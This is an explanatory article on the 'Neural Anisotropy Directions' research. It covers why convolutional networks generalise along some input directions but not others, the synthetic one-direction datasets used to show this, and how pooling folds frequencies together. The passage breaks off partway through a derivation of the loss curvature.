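# Neural anisotropy directions: why convolutional networks learn some input directions and miss others

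## Directions in image space and the parts of a convolutional network

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional neural network with 121 layers, to separate two classes of synthetic images. The classes differ along a single direction in the space of images, and the images are otherwise random noise. With the amount of noise held fixed, that direction alone determines whether the network succeeds. For some directions, the network fits its training examples but fails on new ones, even though logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in machine learning, can separate the classes.

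A network's architecture is the layout of its layers before training sets its weights. The directions that a network has difficulty learning differ between architectures, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proposed describing each architecture by its neural anisotropy directions (NADs), a list of directions in image space ordered by how readily the architecture separates data along them. "Anisotropic" means unequal in different directions. Researchers in this field say that an architecture "prefers" one direction to another when training arrives more often, or sooner, at a solution that uses the first than at one that uses the second.

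### Images as points

A grayscale image of D pixels is a list of D numbers, so it is a point in a space with one axis per pixel. The synthetic images in these experiments are 32 by 32 pixels, so D is 1,024. A direction is a list of D numbers whose squares add up to 1. It has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. Moving an image along a direction means adding a multiple of that picture to the image.

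In an image with two pixels, the brightness direction (1, 1)/√2 raises both pixels together, and the contrast direction (1, −1)/√2 raises the left pixel and lowers the right one. We project an image onto a direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The image (0.9, 0.7) has a projection of 1.13 onto brightness and 0.14 onto contrast.

Suppose that class A holds the images (0.9, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.2), and class B holds (0.7, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.4). Every image in A projects to 0.14 on the contrast direction and every image in B to −0.14. On the brightness direction both classes have the same two values, 1.13 and 0.42, so brightness doesn't help tell them apart, even though it varies more than contrast. A dataset is linearly separable when a line (for two pixels) or a hyperplane (for more) leaves the classes on opposite sides. Here that line is the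 diagonal on which both pixels are equal. The synthetic datasets have the same structure in more dimensions, with a small class difference along one direction and larger random variation along the other 1,023.

### Fourier directions and how to read their maps

Nobody can test every direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so experimenters have to choose a set. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mostly chose waves, on the ground that waves describe the features of standard vision datasets well. An image with a single row of eight pixels is small enough to write out all of its waves:

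| Cycles across the row | Cosine wave | Sine wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1 | 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71 |
| 2 | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| 3 | 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, 1, −0.71 |
| 4 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | none |

The top row of the table is the constant, which changes all pixels equally. The bottom row is the fastest wave that eight pixels can represent, whose sign flips at every pixel. Five cycles would give the same cosine values as three, so the table stops at four. It omits the sine at zero and four cycles because the sine is zero at every pixel. The other frequencies require both a cosine and a sine, because a weighted sum of the two can place the crests anywhere along the row.

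That makes eight waves for eight pixels. They are mutually perpendicular, and dividing each by its length (√8 for the constant and the fastest wave, 2 for the rest) gives an orthonormal basis. Any eight-pixel image is therefore a sum of these scaled waves, each multiplied by the image's projection onto it. For example, the edge (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a projection of 1.41 onto the constant, 0.50 and 1.21 onto the slowest cosine and sine, and exactly zero onto the fastest wave. The constant and the slowest pair account for about 93 per cent of the edge's squared length.

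Photographs show the same imbalance. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and found them concentrated in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. High frequencies also carry useful information. When the same group trained networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the high frequencies, accuracy still exceeded 50 per cent, although people can barely see the patterns that remain.

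A two-dimensional wave has two frequencies, the number of cycles from top to bottom and the number from left to right. Their ratio sets the orientation of the stripes, and higher frequencies make the stripes finer. On a 32 by 32 grid, zero cycles down and three across gives three broad vertical bands, while sixteen in each direction gives a one-pixel checkerboard. A Fourier direction is one such cosine or sine image, scaled to length one. The grid has 1,024 Fourier directions, of which 514 are cosines and 510 are sines. The four frequencies without a sine are those of the constant image, the horizontal and vertical one-pixel stripes, and the checkerboard.

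A frequency map lays these waves out on a 32 by 32 square, with the constant at the centre, finer waves farther out, and the checkerboard in the corner. In complex notation, each real wave has two coefficients, one at a positive and one at a negative frequency, so it appears at two mirror-image positions on opposite sides of the centre. For their accuracy maps, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the cosine directions and copied the results into the mirrored half to make the maps easier to read, so the symmetry of those maps is only a drawing convention. A separate run with the sine directions gave similar results.

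The accuracy maps of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues look like the heat maps of Yin and colleagues but measure something different. Each position in an accuracy map represents a separate dataset and a network trained on it from scratch, and the colour shows that network's accuracy on new images from the dataset. Each heat map describes a single network that has already learned to classify photographs. Yin and colleagues add waves of fixed strength to the test photographs, one wave at a time, and record the error rate for each. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on data augmentation, includes a heat map for CIFAR-10 in which an ordinary network's error exceeds 80 per cent for high-frequency waves. This error rate measures how badly a wave disturbs a trained network, not whether the network could have learned a class difference along that wave.

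### The parts of a convolutional network

Logistic regression multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. The D learned weights define a direction in image space, so the method projects the image onto that direction (up to scale) and compares the result with a threshold. A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes many such weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to each, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It then feeds the results to another layer of the same kind.

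Neither method takes into account which pixels are next to each other. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains that a fully connected layer takes the image as a flattened list and ignores its layout.

A convolutional layer has the layout of the pixels built in. It slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes the weighted sum of the pixels underneath at each position. Dumoulin and Visin write this as a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns for a 4 by 4 image and a 3 by 3 kernel. A fully connected layer of that size would have 64 free weights, while the convolution has nine, repeated in every row, with zeros elsewhere. Because the weights repeat, sliding one kernel over a wave in steps of one pixel returns, away from the borders, a wave of the same frequency with a different height and perhaps a shift.

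Several further parts act on what the convolution produces.

Stride is how far the kernel moves between outputs. A stride of two gives the same result as a stride of one followed by discarding every second output along each axis, so it is a form of subsampling.

Pooling also slides a window over the values, but it computes a fixed summary, usually the average or the maximum, instead of applying learned weights. The window typically moves more than one position at a time, so pooling outputs fewer values than it receives.

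Padding supplies values where the kernel extends past the image border. D2L's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example in which a 3 by 3 kernel of ones is applied to a 5 by 5 image of ones surrounded by zeros. The output is 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners, although the image is uniform. Circular padding, which takes the missing values from the opposite side of the image, would give 9 everywhere.

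Depth is the number of layers in the stack. Each 3 by 3 layer with a stride of one widens the image patch that can affect a single output by two pixels, so it takes sixteen such layers to span an image 32 pixels wide. Larger strides widen the patch faster. In D2L's comparison of three-layer stacks, strides of 1, 1 and 1 give a patch 7 pixels wide, and strides of 2, 2 and 1 give one 15 pixels wide.

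In the classic design, the readout is a final fully connected layer that computes one score for each class from the remaining values. For two classes, one score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

### Why some architectures treat all directions alike

A fully connected network does not favour any input direction over another when training begins. Rotating the whole 1,024-dimensional space changes the numbers that represent each image but keeps all distances the same. (Turning the picture on the page is one such rotation, but most scramble it beyond recognition.) The first layer can compensate exactly if its weights undergo the same rotation. Independent Gaussian starting weights have the same distribution after rotation, so plain gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, does equally well on average with the original and rotated data.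 A convolutional layer can't compensate in this way, because the rotated weights would no longer be nine numbers repeated across the image.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that logistic regression and ReLU networks with one hidden layer start without a directional bias. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extends the result to ReLU MLPs of any depth. Consistent with this, the one MLP that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested, with three hidden layers of 500 units, generalised perfectly along every direction in their test. Treating all directions equally helps when any direction could be the useful one, but only some directions could be useful in photographs, so these results don't make MLPs better image classifiers than convolutional networks.

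### Inductive bias

If training on the earlier two-pixel classes uses only (0.9, 0.7) from A and (0.2, 0.4) from B, the contrast direction still separates them. But the A image is also brighter, so a cut on brightness fits the training data just as well. The contrast cut correctly classifies the A image left out of training, (0.4, 0.2), but the brightness cut does not.

Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Networks have several inductive biases, including one towards simple functions. The directional inductive bias is the part that depends on the direction in which a solution separates the data. With 1,024 pixels and a finite sample, noise produces far more accidental patterns than in the two-pixel example, and a large network is flexible enough to fit them.

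Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues favour this explanation for the DenseNet-121 result, though they call it only plausible. They base it mainly on the observation that nearly all the networks they compared reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, even when they failed on new ones. A network that lacked the capacity for the task would have failed on both.

### Input gradients and adversarial perturbations

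The input gradient of a network at a given image is a list of D numbers, each the rate at which the score changes as one pixel changes. For logistic regression, with the score taken before its conversion to a probability, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every image. For a deeper network, it varies from image to image. If f is the score, x the image and δ a small change to the image, then f(x + δ) − f(x) is approximately the dot product of δ and the gradient. Movahedi and colleagues point out that, among all small changes of a given length, the one along the gradient therefore changes the score most and may flip the prediction.

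In the two-pixel case, let the score be the left pixel minus the right, so that the gradient is (1, −1). The image (0.55, 0.45) has a score of 0.10 and belongs to A. Lowering the left pixel by 0.06 and raising the right by 0.06 reduces the score to −0.02, which puts the image in B. Adding 0.06 to both pixels is a change of the same length but does not affect the score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to alter a classifier's answer. Larger images are easier to attack because a thousand pixel changes, each too faint to notice, can all push the score in the same direction.

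Unlike a gradient, which depends on the network's weights, the direction in which classes differ is a property of the data. The two directions can coincide in a well-trained classifier, as they do in this example, but their definitions don't require it.

Research on neural networks also uses the word "anisotropy" to describe hidden layers. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) describes how the functions inside a network can single out certain axes, and how the internal representations then cluster along those axes during training. Neural anisotropy directions, by contrast, are directions in the input space. Each is a pattern of pixels, and a network can treat such patterns unequally whatever shape its hidden representations take.

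## Controlled experiments on data separable along one direction

A fair comparison of directions needs datasets that differ only in the direction that separates the classes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built one such dataset, called D(v), for each direction v. The construction extends the two-pixel example of brightness and contrast to 1,024 pixels.

### The dataset and its scale

Every image x in D(v) has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the formula for the image is

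x = εyv + w.

The term εyv puts the image at +ε or −ε along v, depending on its class. The term w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v and zero along v, so its covariance matrix is σ²(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. To generate an image, one draws 1,024 independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, removes their component along v, and adds or subtracts εv, depending on the class.

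The projection of the finished image onto v is exactly ε or −ε, so its sign gives the class without error, however large σ is. The noise is equally strong in all directions perpendicular to v, so a rotation that takes v to another direction v′ turns D(v) into D(v′). Every dataset in the family therefore holds the same amount of information about the labels, and if a learning method reliably does better on one than on another, the difference is due to the method.

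*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, used data with one separating direction and noise in all the others. It used these data to measure how far an image has to move in each direction before a trained network classifies it differently.

For the main accuracy maps, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues set ε to 1 and σ to 3. The noise then has a typical length of 3 × √1,023, or about 96, while the signal has length 1, so the signal contributes roughly one part in 9,200 of an image's squared length. For a typical cosine direction, the signal changes no pixel by more than 0.044, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 3, so the images would look like static to a person.

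A linear classifier therefore has to find v quite precisely. If the angle between its weights and v is α, its accuracy on new images is Φ(ε / (σ tan α)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At σ = 3, accuracy is 97 per cent when α is 10 degrees, but only 63 per cent when α is 45 degrees. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v, so its accuracy is about 50 per cent, which is chance.

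### The training runs

Each dataset has 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained every network for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each weight update from a small batch of images. Batches of 128 images gave about 1,600 updates per network. They used cross-entropy loss, decreased the learning rate linearly from a maximum of 0.5, and added no explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

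An accuracy map for one architecture takes at least 514 training runs, because each of the 514 cosine directions needs its own dataset and network.

The group did not tune these settings extensively, and it claims only relative differences between datasets. Within one architecture, every direction gets the same settings, so a difference between two cells of a map is hard to attribute to the settings alone. Comparisons between architectures are weaker, because a learning rate that suits one network may suit another badly.

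### Results on the Fourier directions

The maps cover four convolutional networks. LeNet is a small design from the 1990s. VGG is a plain stack of 3 by 3 convolutions. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

The logistic regression baseline classified the test images almost perfectly for every direction. The convolutional networks did so only for some directions, and DenseNet-121 for only a few. All the networks except LeNet fitted their training images almost perfectly for every direction.

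The frequencies a network learns depend on its architecture. In a blog post about the work, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues remark that the preferred directions of most convolutional networks seem to lie mainly at low frequencies. Frequency alone does not reliably predict accuracy, however, because accuracy on the Fourier directions does not fall steadily as frequency rises, and two waves of similar frequency can give different results.

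The group also measured how quickly training converges by counting the updates each network needed to reach a small training loss. For this test it lowered σ to 0.5, which reduces the length of the noise vector to about 16. Even with this little noise, training took much longer for some directions than for others. Slow convergence may explain the failures at σ = 3. A network that picks up v slowly has time to fit accidental patterns in the noise first. Once it uses those patterns to classify the training images correctly and with confidence, the images contribute almost nothing to further updates, so training can stall before the network has learned v.

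### Why logistic regression has to use v

Logistic regression cannot separate the training images by their noise alone. The labels are independent of the noise, so a linear cut would have to fit labels that are effectively coin tosses. A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 gives the probability that such a cut exists. For 10,000 images, 1,023 noise directions and a free constant, it equals the probability of getting at most 1,023 heads in 9,999 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is about 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so the probability is effectively zero. As a rule of thumb, a linear cut can fit random labels for up to about twice as many points as there are dimensions, and this training set has nearly ten times as many.

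No noise direction puts every training image on its correct side, so a linear model that fits the training set must put weight on v. This also explains why logistic regression ends up close to v. When the weights point exactly along v, every training image lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary. Tilting the weights towards a noise direction moves at least one image closer to the boundary, because that direction has at least one image on the wrong side. The direction v therefore leaves the widest gap between the classes, and gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the boundary with the widest gap.

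A large convolutional network has millions of weights and can draw curved boundaries, so Cover's count does not restrict it. It can memorise, meaning it fits the training labels using random patterns in the noise that don't recur in new images. Earlier research had shown that networks memorise data whose labels carry no information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that a network may memorise instead of using a feature that separates the classes perfectly.

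In a review of the paper published by FlyScholarsCS (2021), an anonymous reviewer asks whether the failing networks found a poor linear cut or a non-linear solution. The counting argument answers this for networks with test accuracy near 50 per cent. The normal of a linear cut with that accuracy would be almost perpendicular to v, so the cut would have to separate the training images almost entirely by their noise, and no such cut exists for 10,000 images. A network that fits nearly all its training images but performs near chance on new ones must therefore have learned a non-linear boundary. The argument doesn't settle the question for networks whose test accuracy is only somewhat below perfect.

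### Why capacity is not the whole answer

Size alone does not explain why the convolutional networks fail on some directions. It makes memorisation possible, but the directions in these datasets are all equivalent up to a rotation, and a network has the same number of weights for each one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue in the blog post that if complexity were the cause, a network would show the same test accuracy for every v. Their ablation supports this argument, since removing the pooling layers increases a network's capacity but makes its accuracy more uniform across frequencies.

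The MLP that generalised along every direction in its test is a more direct comparison. The group used the same ε = 1 and σ = 3, and the MLP had about a million weights, or a hundred per training image, which gave it ample capacity to memorise. Its success agrees with a theorem the group cites, which shows that SGD learns linearly separable data with heavily overparameterised two-layer fully connected networks. The theorem has little bearing on convolutional architectures.

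A rough calculation shows why a flexible network can still learn to rely on v. If we multiply each training image by its label and average the results, the noise mostly cancels, and the average has a length of 1 along v but only about 0.03 along any other given direction. Early in training, the gradient updates of a network that responds equally to all directions have roughly this form, so they are about 30 times larger along v than along any other given direction. This advantage can disappear if the network starts out much less sensitive to v than to other directions.

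Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the convolutional networks on Fourier directions, but tested the MLP on its own neural anisotropy directions, estimated from the gradients of randomly initialised copies. This inconsistency makes little difference for an architecture with no directional bias. Such an architecture has no true ranking of directions, so the estimated ranking reflects sampling error and the directions are effectively an arbitrary set of 1,024 perpendicular ones. The group did find a mild decline in the strengths associated with the MLP's directions, but attributes it to the finite number of gradient samples and conjectures that it would vanish with infinitely many.

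A rotation turns any D(v) into any other, and plain gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights does equally well on rotated data. Success on one arbitrary basis therefore implies success on the Fourier basis too, on average. Software often draws the starting weights from a uniform distribution instead, which makes the symmetry approximate. The discrepancy should be small for waves, because they spread over the whole image and each unit receives 1,024 inputs.

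*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that a second fully connected network, an MLP with ten hidden layers of 500 units, also learned data of this kind, with 100 per cent test accuracy. The setting was much easier, with ε = 5 and σ = 1, so this result is little evidence of how the network would perform with noise at σ = 3.

### Changing the noise level

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the Fourier maps with σ at 0, 1 and 3. A simple benchmark for the results is a linear classifier that uses the average of the label-multiplied images as its weights, without any training. For N training images, its expected accuracy is about Φ(ε²√N / (σ²√(D − 1))). This accuracy depends on the noise but not on v.

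| σ | Typical length of the noise | Accuracy of the averaging rule | Behaviour of the convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | All succeed except LeNet, which misses a few directions |
| 0.5 | 16 | over 99.99% | Some directions take much longer to learn |
| 1 | 32 | 99.9% | Accuracy suffers from the noise, slightly less for ResNet-18 |
| 3 | 96 | 64% | Accuracy varies strongly with the direction |

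Logistic regression generalised perfectly at all three noise levels in the maps. At σ = 1, the averaging rule would also classify almost every image correctly, so the training set contains plenty of information even for directions on which a convolutional network fails. At σ = 3, the task is harder for a crude method like averaging.

In the σ = 0 row, there is no noise, so D(v) contains only two distinct images, v and −v, and the test set repeats the training set. The other three networks' success there shows that the signal gets through their layers in some form, but not that they have learned to separate the classes along v in general, because almost any boundary that passes between the two images classifies both correctly.

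Overfitting can't explain LeNet's failures at σ = 0, because there is no noise to fit. The network fails to tell two fixed images apart within 20 epochs, either because its layers destroy the difference between them or because training is too slow to find it. For the noisy maps, the FlyScholarsCS reviewer suggests that lost information could affect LeNet, because it would keep a network from reaching perfect training accuracy and only LeNet fell short of that.

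### Changing the set of directions

At a given frequency and orientation, the sine and cosine directions have the same stripes, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If accuracy depended on where the crests fall on the pixel grid, the sine and cosine accuracy maps would look different. They show the same kind of pattern, apart from gaps in the sine map at the four frequencies that have no sine, so frequency and orientation matter more than position.

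As a control, the group replaced the waves with the columns of a random orthonormal matrix and trained LeNet and ResNet-18 on the resulting datasets, again with ε = 1 and σ = 3. For each network, accuracy was low and about the same on most of the datasets. In the *Supplementary material* (2020) to the conference submission, the accuracy axis runs from 58 to 63 per cent for LeNet and from 52 to 56 per cent for ResNet-18, below the 64 per cent that the averaging rule would reach.

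This uniformity is compatible with a strong directional bias, because a random direction mixes all the waves in small and nearly equal amounts. Suppose an architecture could use only 100 of the 1,024 Fourier directions. A random v would have about 10 per cent of its squared length among those 100, and the share would fall between 7 and 13 per cent for nearly all random choices, so no random direction would stand out. A perfect classifier restricted to the 100 usable directions would reach about 54 per cent accuracy on such a dataset, which is in the range of the ResNet-18 plot. Real preferences are gradual, so the 100 is only an illustration, but the same averaging takes place.

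*Hold me tight!* describes a related difficulty in measurements on trained networks. A random subspace always overlaps a little with the separating direction, and this overlap hides the difference between directions where the boundary is near and those where it is far.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that random directions can't reveal which directions an architecture is biased toward. The control also implies that the good results on the Fourier maps come from a special set of directions, since at this noise level the two networks tested do badly on a typical direction in image space. The waves form an informative basis because convolution and pooling treat different frequencies differently, but they may not line up exactly with an architecture's own ranking of directions.

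### A preference rather than an inability

The experiments show a difference between directions for one particular noise level, number of training images and training recipe.

Networks that failed on a direction may still be able to learn it. All but LeNet learn every Fourier direction in the trivial case without noise, and with enough training images ResNet-18 eventually generalises perfectly at σ = 3, wherever the separating direction falls in its own ranking. More images help because accidental patterns become rarer and harder to fit while the signal along v stays the same. Longer training on the same 10,000 images would probably help less, because once the network has fitted them, little error remains to push it towards v. Ortiz Jimenez's doctoral thesis, *The inductive bias of deep learning* (2023), likewise describes the finding as an inductive bias that depends on the direction of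 separability.

The data are also unusually clean, with no noise along v and no wrong labels, so a linear classifier can always separate the classes perfectly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues leave open how directional bias affects networks on data that no classifier can separate completely.

The four reviewers who assessed Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, disagreed more about its importance than its correctness. One thought the experiments were enough to demonstrate the effect clearly. Another accepted that the effect exists but remained unconvinced, even after the authors' reply, that it is related to how well current networks perform on real tasks, which experiments on synthetic data can't establish.

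Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2020) released code for the linearly separable experiments, with precomputed directions for logistic regression and the four convolutional networks. Movahedi and colleagues ran a related test with classes that form concentric circles in a plane. They found that ResNet-18 seldom generalises when the plane is random, whereas MLPs do generalise. Their non-linear test supports the 2020 result, but the two papers are not fully independent because they share an author, Moosavi-Dezfooli.

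All four convolutional networks in the maps date from 2017 or earlier. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, a natural next step. The FlyScholarsCS reviewer suggests adding MLP-Mixer and similar designs. These architectures have less built-in spatial structure than a convolutional network but more than a plain MLP, so mapping them could show how much structure it takes to produce a directional bias.

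## How pooling favours some frequencies: theory and ablation

To find out why accuracy varied across frequencies, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all the pooling layers from their networks and retrained them on the Fourier datasets. Accuracy improved and became roughly equal across frequencies. They conclude that pooling is a major source of the directional bias. They present the result as colour maps without accuracy figures, so the evidence is stronger for the evenness than for the size of the gain.

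### What the ablation removed

The ablation is evidence against capacity as the cause of the overfitting, because removing pooling makes a network larger. In the classic LeNet layout, a 32 by 32 image reaches the first fully connected layer as 16 maps of 5 by 5, or 400 values. Without the two pooling layers, the 16 maps are 24 by 24, or 9,216 values, so the layer needs 23 times as many weights.

The larger fully connected layers may also account for some of the evenness. A network whose readout receives every position at full resolution is closer to an MLP, and MLPs have no directional bias. The ablation can't separate this effect from the effect of removing pooling itself.

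The networks also use pooling to different degrees. In their standard forms, LeNet and VGG subsample only by pooling, while ResNet-18 subsamples mainly by strided convolutions. *Modified ResNet-18 for Small Images*, a page on the teaching wiki 1Cademy, describes the usual adaptation to small images, which removes the early max-pooling layer and leaves the residual blocks unchanged. Three of the four groups of blocks still use stride to halve the height and width of the feature maps, and the only pooling left is a global average at the end, which reduces each final map to one number.

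Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do not specify, in the paper or in the README of their code, whether the ablation changed any strides. If it did not, the ResNet-18 result may show only the effect of removing the final average.

### How subsampling folds frequencies together

Average pooling is a convolution with fixed, equal weights followed by subsampling, which keeps every S-th result. Subsampling can make different waves identical, an effect called aliasing. In the earlier table of eight-pixel waves, for example, the cosines with one and three cycles both have the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at every other pixel.

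Suppose that a row of D pixels has M = D/S values left after pooling. Let x̂[i] be the input's coefficient at frequency i, and m[i] the factor by which the averaging window scales that frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write the output coefficients as

ẑ[t] = (1/√S) Σₖ m[t + kM] x̂[t + kM], with k running from 0 to S − 1.

Each output coefficient is a sum of S input coefficients, and the later layers receive only the sum. Positions in the upper half of the range represent negative frequencies, so with eight pixels, position 5 represents frequency −3, a wave with three cycles.

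Folding does no harm if the signal has no frequencies above M/2 cycles, which is the Nyquist condition from signal processing. *Morphological Representation Theory in the Fourier Inf-Semilattice* (Angulo, 2026) derives the same condition for strided pooling from lattice theory. Averaging over a small window weakens most of the higher frequencies without removing them, so some folding remains.

### Eight pixels averaged in pairs

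A small example, with eight pixels averaged in pairs and ε = σ = 1, shows how folding hurts a classifier. The cosine with one cycle averages to (0.85, −0.35, −0.85, 0.35). The sine with three cycles averages to (0.35, −0.15, −0.35, 0.15), which is the same pattern at 0.41 times the height.

If the classes differ along the cosine, averaging gives the signal and the noise along the three-cycle sine the same pattern, so no later layer can separate them. The remaining waves average to perpendicular patterns or to zero, so they do not interfere. The signal is then ±1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.41, so the best accuracy is Φ(1/0.41), or 99.2 per cent. If the classes differ along the three-cycle sine instead, the signal is ±0.41, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the best accuracy is 66.1 per cent.

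Averaging in pairs multiplies a wave with ℓ cycles by cos(πℓ/8) and the wave that folds onto it by sin(πℓ/8). The best possible accuracy is therefore Φ((ε/σ) cot(πℓ/8)). The table gives this accuracy for the cosine directions with ε = 1 at several noise levels, including σ = 3, the level used in the main accuracy maps.

| Cycles ℓ | Scaling factor m[ℓ] | Best accuracy, σ = 1 | Best accuracy, σ = 3 |
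|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 99.2% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 84.1% | 63.1% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Before pooling, every accuracy in the table would be 100 per cent.

At two cycles, the result also depends on where the crests fall. Moving the wave half a pixel one way gives the repeating pattern 1, 1, −1, −1, which averaging in pairs preserves, so the best accuracy would be 100 per cent. Moving it half a pixel the other way gives 1, −1, −1, 1, where each pair averages to zero, so the best accuracy would be 50 per cent.

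### The general accuracy formula

For any window and any S, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a theorem on the best accuracy that any classifier can reach after pooling. In the notation used here, it is

Φ( (ε/σ) · √(S/2) · |m[ℓ]| / √(Σₖ |m[ℓ + kM]|²) ), with k running from 1 to S − 1.

The fraction compares the frequency that carries the signal with the frequencies that fold onto it. The factor √(S/2) appears to be a mistake. The folding equation scales signal and noise by the same 1/√S, so S should cancel, but the proof in the supplement scales only the noise. The supplement also restates the theorem with a constant smaller by a factor of √2. For S = 2, the factor in the main text is 1, and the formula matches the direct calculation above. The factor doesn't affect the ranking of frequencies, since it is the same for all of them.

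With larger pooling windows, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as frequency rises. The group plots its formula for 128 pixels averaged four at a time. This averaging cancels the waves with 32 and 64 cycles, so accuracy at those frequencies can't exceed 50 per cent. Between them it recovers to about 61 per cent, near 47 cycles, if ε = σ and the extra factor is left out. The accuracy maps of real networks aren't monotonic in frequency either, although those networks have many layers and this calculation covers one.

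In these examples, the preference comes from averaging, not subsampling. If we keep every other one of the eight pixels without averaging first, m[ℓ] is 1 for every frequency, and at ε = σ = 1 the best accuracy is 84.1 per cent for zero, one, three and four cycles. (The result for two cycles again depends on the position of the wave's crests.) Subsampling alone still loses information, but it doesn't favour any frequency band. A strided convolution uses learned weights instead of a fixed averaging window, so ResNet-18 could keep its strides and still become much less biased without pooling.

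The global average at the end of ResNet-18 can have a particularly strong effect. Three strides of two reduce a side of 32 pixels to four positions. If the padding is circular, shifting the input by eight pixels shifts the final map by one position and leaves its average unchanged. But if a wave's number of cycles along either axis is not a multiple of four, a shift of eight or sixteen pixels along that axis turns the wave into its negative, which exchanges the two classes. The network's output therefore cannot depend on the class, whatever its weights, and accuracy stays at 50 per cent. Only waves with 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 cycles along each axis are exempt. Ordinary zero padding breaks the symmetry, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to the real network, but it shows how one pooling layer could matter so much in a network that subsamples by stride.

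### What convolutions can recover before pooling

The limits in the table apply when pooling acts directly on the pixels. In a network, convolutions come first and can remove the interfering frequencies before they fold.

One small kernel is enough to stop noise from overlapping with the three-cycle signal after pooling. Sliding the weights (1, −1.41, 1) along the row, with the ends joined, turns the one-cycle wave into zeros and multiplies the three-cycle wave by −2.83. This raises the best accuracy from 66.1 to 100 per cent.

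Pooling can erase the difference between the highest-frequency wave and its negative, whatever kernels the network uses. The noiseless dataset contains only these two images, (1, −1, 1, −1, …) and its negative. Convolutions with a stride of one, followed by ReLU, turn both into patterns that repeat every two pixels, and the second pattern is the first shifted by one pixel. A pooling window that covers two pixels and moves by two therefore contains the same two values for either image. The average and maximum are the same for both images, so the layers that follow receive identical inputs.

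In two dimensions, the same argument applies to every wave with sixteen cycles along at least one axis, apart from effects at the image border. This may explain why LeNet fails on a few directions even without noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do not identify the cause of those failures.

### Why some filters take longer to learn

For most frequencies, then, a suitable filter exists and training has to find it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that pooling makes this search slower for some frequencies than for others. They study the model

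f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x).

Here x is a list of D frequency coefficients, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list φ has one learned weight per frequency and stands for a long stack of convolutions. The fixed list m represents the effect of the pooling window, the matrix A does the folding, and θ holds the M learned weights of the readout.

In this model, the data also have noise along the signal: x = εyeₗ + w, where eₗ is 1 at frequency ℓ and 0 elsewhere, and the noise w has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The best filter sets φ[ℓ] to 1/m[ℓ] and every other entry to zero, so no other frequency folds onto the signal. Its accuracy is Φ(ε/σ) at every frequency that pooling doesn't cancel completely, so any remaining difference between those frequencies must come from training.

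The speed of training depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as a weight changes. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives. For the squared error (y − f(x))², and with independent Gaussian starting weights, the average Hessian with respect to φ is

2σ_θ²ε²m[ℓ]² diag(eₗ) + 2σ_θ²σ² diag(m²),

where σ_θ² is the variance of the readout weights and diag places a list on the diagonal of a matrix. The first term comes from the signal and the second from the noise.

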